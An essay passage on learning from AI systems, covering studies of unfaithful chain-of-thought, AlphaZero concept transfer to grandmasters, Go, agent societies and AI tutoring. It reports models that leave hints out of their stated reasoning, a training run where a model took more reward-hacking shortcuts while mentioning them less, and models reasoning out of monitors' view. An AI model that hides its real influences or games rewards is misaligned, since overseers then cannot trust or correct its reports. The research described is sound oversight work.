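A common way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to plant a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to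 be longer, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of a faithful one.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. When a hint changed its answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint 39.7 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9 per cent of the time. A model's family and training predicted how often it mentioned the hint better than its size did, so developers can probably influence how much their models disclose.

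Two of Young's results matter particularly for teaching. When the hint invited models to agree with somebody's opinion, they mentioned the hint only 53.9 per cent of the time. A student who suggests an answer might therefore hear it back with reasons that seem independent. Young also found, by counting keywords, that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A student who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint, even when the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

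The exact percentages depend on how researchers count. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. But the gap between reasoning and answers is more than four times as large.

Models may also leave out the influences a student most needs to know about, such as the clue that led to the solution. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

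The problem also occurs on ordinary test questions, without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models that gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

People misreport what influences them too. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. The physicists Collins learned from must have misreported their influences in the same way, and he became fluent anyway. But he heard many physicists argue with one another, and the instruments sometimes proved them wrong. Someone who learned from a single model's account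 of its own reasoning would have neither safeguard.

An explanation can also teach something without describing how anyone found the answer. Students learn from published proofs even though mathematicians leave out their false starts. A student who wants to know why an answer is right therefore needs sound reasons more than an accurate account of how it was found. That account matters more to a supervisor who has to judge the answer. If a model took its answer from a hint and then wrote a justification, the supervisor would examine the justification and have no reason to ask about the hint. By contrast, Collins could challenge Barry Barish because Barish, when asked, said plainly that the prototype had run without power recycling.

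### How training changes what models disclose

Training can make a model stop mentioning what it does. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

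If the signs in the solutions tracked the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that scored the model, and talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence about shortcuts in the affected run. That run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A laboratory that punished technicians for recording failed runs would probably get similar results, and a newcomer who learned from its notebooks would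 think the apparatus hardly ever failed.

Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. In September 2026, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. If a model could design a detector without writing anything down, people who wanted to know how it did so would have to rely on its explanation afterwards.

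Developers could also train models to disclose more. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and all three became easier to monitor. The method also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

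This would help someone predict what a model is about to do, but it might not help a student much. If a note read only "apply the usual correction", an experienced reader could predict the next step exactly, while a newcomer would learn nothing about the correction or when to use it.

### Whether AI agents develop a language of their own

If AI agents did the work of a field together, they might develop a practice language that people could try to learn. Researchers have begun to study large populations of agents, mostly on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The site has posts, comments, votes and thousands of topical communities, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reported that it had over two million registered members.

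Some findings suggest that agents do adapt to one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. *Form Without Function* (2026) summarises an earlier study of more than 150,000 agents, which formed communities around human interests, such as travel and finance, and around subjects of their own, such as whether AI systems are conscious. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical regularities that researchers see in human online communities.

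These patterns might arise simply because language models were trained on a great deal of human forum discussion and reproduce its habits, without influencing one another much. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site is largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour. On that reading, it looks like a social network but has little of the sustained exchange through which Collins became fluent.

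It is also unclear how much of the activity came from the agents themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a site with no human users, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* mentions continuing debates about whether people were present and how to verify that an account belonged to an agent.

Even if the norms are real, they concern how to post on a discussion site. Moltbook's agents do not share a job, so they have no common practice to talk about. The agents in Maier's experiment, which reran one another's code, are closer to a working community. If one of those agents had named a recurring fault and others had begun to use the name, a practice language would have started to form. Researchers could look for such words in the records of agents that work together, then test whether a person who has read the records can use them correctly in a new case.

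### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most careful attempt to teach people what a machine has learned used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that cannot talk. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and became stronger than any human. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers looked inside the program for ideas that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

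AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position and suggests moves, with a search procedure that explores how the game might continue. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position's activations lie further along that direction when more of the idea is present.

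The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's play contained anything absent from human play. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. In the layer that leads to the choice of move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. AlphaZero's positions were not themselves more varied, since the raw inputs covered 728 directions for AlphaZero and 730 for humans. The extra directions could represent ideas that people lacked, but they did not prove that any such ideas existed.

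To find an idea, Schut and colleagues took a position and compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered. They wrote z⁺ₜ for the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those in the worse line, and looked for a vector v that would

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the worse one throughout. The inequality is reversed for plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small sets most of those numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

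This search produced many vectors that were useless or that represented things players already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each one was useful for teaching. For each vector, they collected positions that illustrated its idea and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on the others. It learned faster from positions that shared an idea than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

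Schut and colleagues then tested the remaining vectors for novelty. They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in human games and from those in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1 per cent. Only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the ideas, with four puzzles for each idea. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations. Nobody named or explained the ideas or told the players which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

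| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). If every puzzle were an independent trial, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty. The players improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

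Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and point out several weaknesses. Some puzzles may have been harder than others. The players may have learned to look for strange moves without grasping the particular ideas. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped distinguish these explanations. The researchers made that comparison for the artificial student but not for the human players, who are few and very busy.

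### What the grandmasters learned

One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, inviting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around the opponent's king, although the detour seemed to achieve nothing. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

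Human players already knew that provoking a weakness can be worthwhile and that a queen is sometimes worth giving up, but they had not combined these ideas in such a position. One grandmaster called a move from another puzzle on the same theme "useful" but its follow-up "not natural". The new knowledge was close enough to the old that an expert could recognise its value once AlphaZero had demonstrated it.

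*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study of the program, helps to explain why the two were so close. It found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game or been rewarded for playing like a person. The game itself seems to lead people and machines to some of the same ideas. If other kinds of work have this effect, people might still partly understand an AI system's methods even if it learned them without human examples.

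However, the grandmasters learned from demonstrations rather than talk. Schut and colleagues avoided written explanations because an explanation might have been wrong and the players could find the pattern for themselves. When the researchers did describe the ideas, they warned that their words might not capture them. Their best description of one idea was roughly that it involved manoeuvring pieces dynamically across the whole board, which is also true of thousands of ordinary games.

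A special interactional expert could not have learned in this way. Someone who could follow chess conversation but not play would have seen a series of unexplained moves and could not have worked out why they were good. The experiment is therefore evidence that a machine can help people who are already skilled improve. Those people might later put what they have learned into words. An outsider could then learn it from them, as Collins did from the physicists, but would still depend on human practitioners.

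### Go players and complexity theorists

Go offers evidence from a whole profession. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Shin and colleagues, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have made. They rated the human decision as better when the difference was smaller. To make these comparisons, they generated 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 for every move.

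Human players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had made before, and such moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Comparing earlier and later years cannot separate the effect of the programs from everything else that changed in professional Go. Players can also memorise the openings a program plays most often, which would raise their scores even if they did not understand the moves, especially as a program did the scoring. A move that is new in the historical record may be one that hundreds of players have just seen in the same program. A profession could produce more new moves for a time and still end up with less variety, as the title of Griffin's article on Go players "all thinking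 alike" suggests.

A player can also make better moves without being able to discuss them. A professional may know that the program rates an early invasion of the corner above other moves, but have no better reason to give than its win percentage. Shin and colleagues measured the quality of moves, so their results do not show how often this happens.

Theoretical computer scientists had to take up a machine's idea in writing, and they did so quickly. The problem they study most is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Checking every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best method would need at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than 1. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis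 with a proof that a computer could check. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Simplifying a proof usually requires seeing which steps matter, so this is better evidence of understanding than a correct answer to a puzzle. It also shows that a community can absorb a surprising result from a machine without years of immersion in the machine's way of working. The researchers had a text in their own field's language and colleagues reading it at the same time. A paper of ordinary length also gave them a much better chance of understanding the result than the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would have.

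Another possible explanation for the speed is that the researchers had AI systems to help them. A model can shorten a proof without anybody learning why it works, so we can't tell from the simpler proofs how much of the understanding was human. A better test would be whether complexity theorists could explain the idea to one another at a blackboard and say where else it might apply. The mathematician whose project stalled on an unclear AI-generated paper could not have done this, despite being trained in the subject.

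### New words and machines that teach

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words (neologisms) for ideas that only one of them has. A good neologism would be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to convey precise information. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied.

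Both words helped a model identify something that people wanted from it. Teaching people a word for something in the model is harder. A chess player could learn a label for AlphaZero's manoeuvre, but would need many examples to know when it applied, and would have to use it with other people to find out whether they meant the same thing. A developer could start by publishing a glossary for its system, but people would still need to use the words with one another.

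Conversation with the system itself might come closer. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim et al., 2025) proposes that a model should actively help people to understand it in conversation. The model would keep track of what a user knows and misunderstands and adjust its explanations, and the user would gradually form a more accurate picture of the model. In the paper's example, a model remembers that a user has said they know nothing about gravitational waves.

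Collins's physicists could tell from his questions what he had failed to grasp, and over the years they stopped explaining things he already knew. A patient model might do this better. But a model that can identify what a student misunderstands can also predict which explanation the student will find convincing, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings made a model's wrong answers more persuasive. A developer could cause the same problem by rewarding its AI tutor whenever students felt they had understood. Testing students on cases they had not discussed with the tutor would be safer, if someone knew the right answers.

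### Learners who start without experts

Nearly all the people in these studies were already contributory experts. The chess players were world champions, the Go players were professionals and the people who simplified the 3-SAT proof were researchers in the subject. Schut and colleagues chose champions partly because the new ideas might lie just within their reach, citing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's account of the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. An idea in this gap for a champion would be far beyond a beginner.

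Schut and colleagues could not train a network from nothing on their small sets of positions, because chess is too complex, so their artificial student was a version of AlphaZero that already understood the game. Because of what it already knew, the student needed only 50 passes through a few examples of an idea to reach a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training through self-play.

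Beginners would also find it harder to notice a bad explanation. A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero's continuation can try the opponent's best replies and see whether the plan still works. A complexity theorist can find a gap in an argument. If a model left out the hint or shortcut that produced its answer, either might notice that the stated reasons were not enough. Beginners would have to take the reasons on trust, and they could easily learn the model's way of justifying answers along with its knowledge.

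A generation without human experts could first learn the field as earlier generations practised it, by solving old problems with known answers, and move on to the machines' newest methods later. In chess, an AI tutor could teach a child the standard openings and endings before showing them one of AlphaZero's queen sacrifices. By then the child would play well enough to test what the tutor said.

This would work best in fields where students can practise often and mistakes show up quickly. A student can play thousands of games of chess or write hundreds of programs. A student of gravitational-wave detection could analyse old data and run simulations, but would seldom get the chance to build an instrument and find noise that nobody had predicted. An AI system that ran real detectors could describe such surprises, but the student would depend on how faithfully it described them.

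The existing studies leave out the learner who matters most to Collins and Evans's theory, someone who never does the work and learns about it only by talking to machines. Researchers could study such learners now in chess. They could recruit adults who do not play, have half of them discuss games for a year with a language model connected to a chess engine, and have the other half discuss the same games with strong players. Everyone would then take part in imitation games with real players, judged by grandmasters. They would also try to find mistakes that the researchers had inserted into commentaries. If the two groups did equally well, talk with machines could replace talk with practitioners in at least one field. This comparison is possible in chess because the game still has plenty of human experts to talk to one group and judge both.
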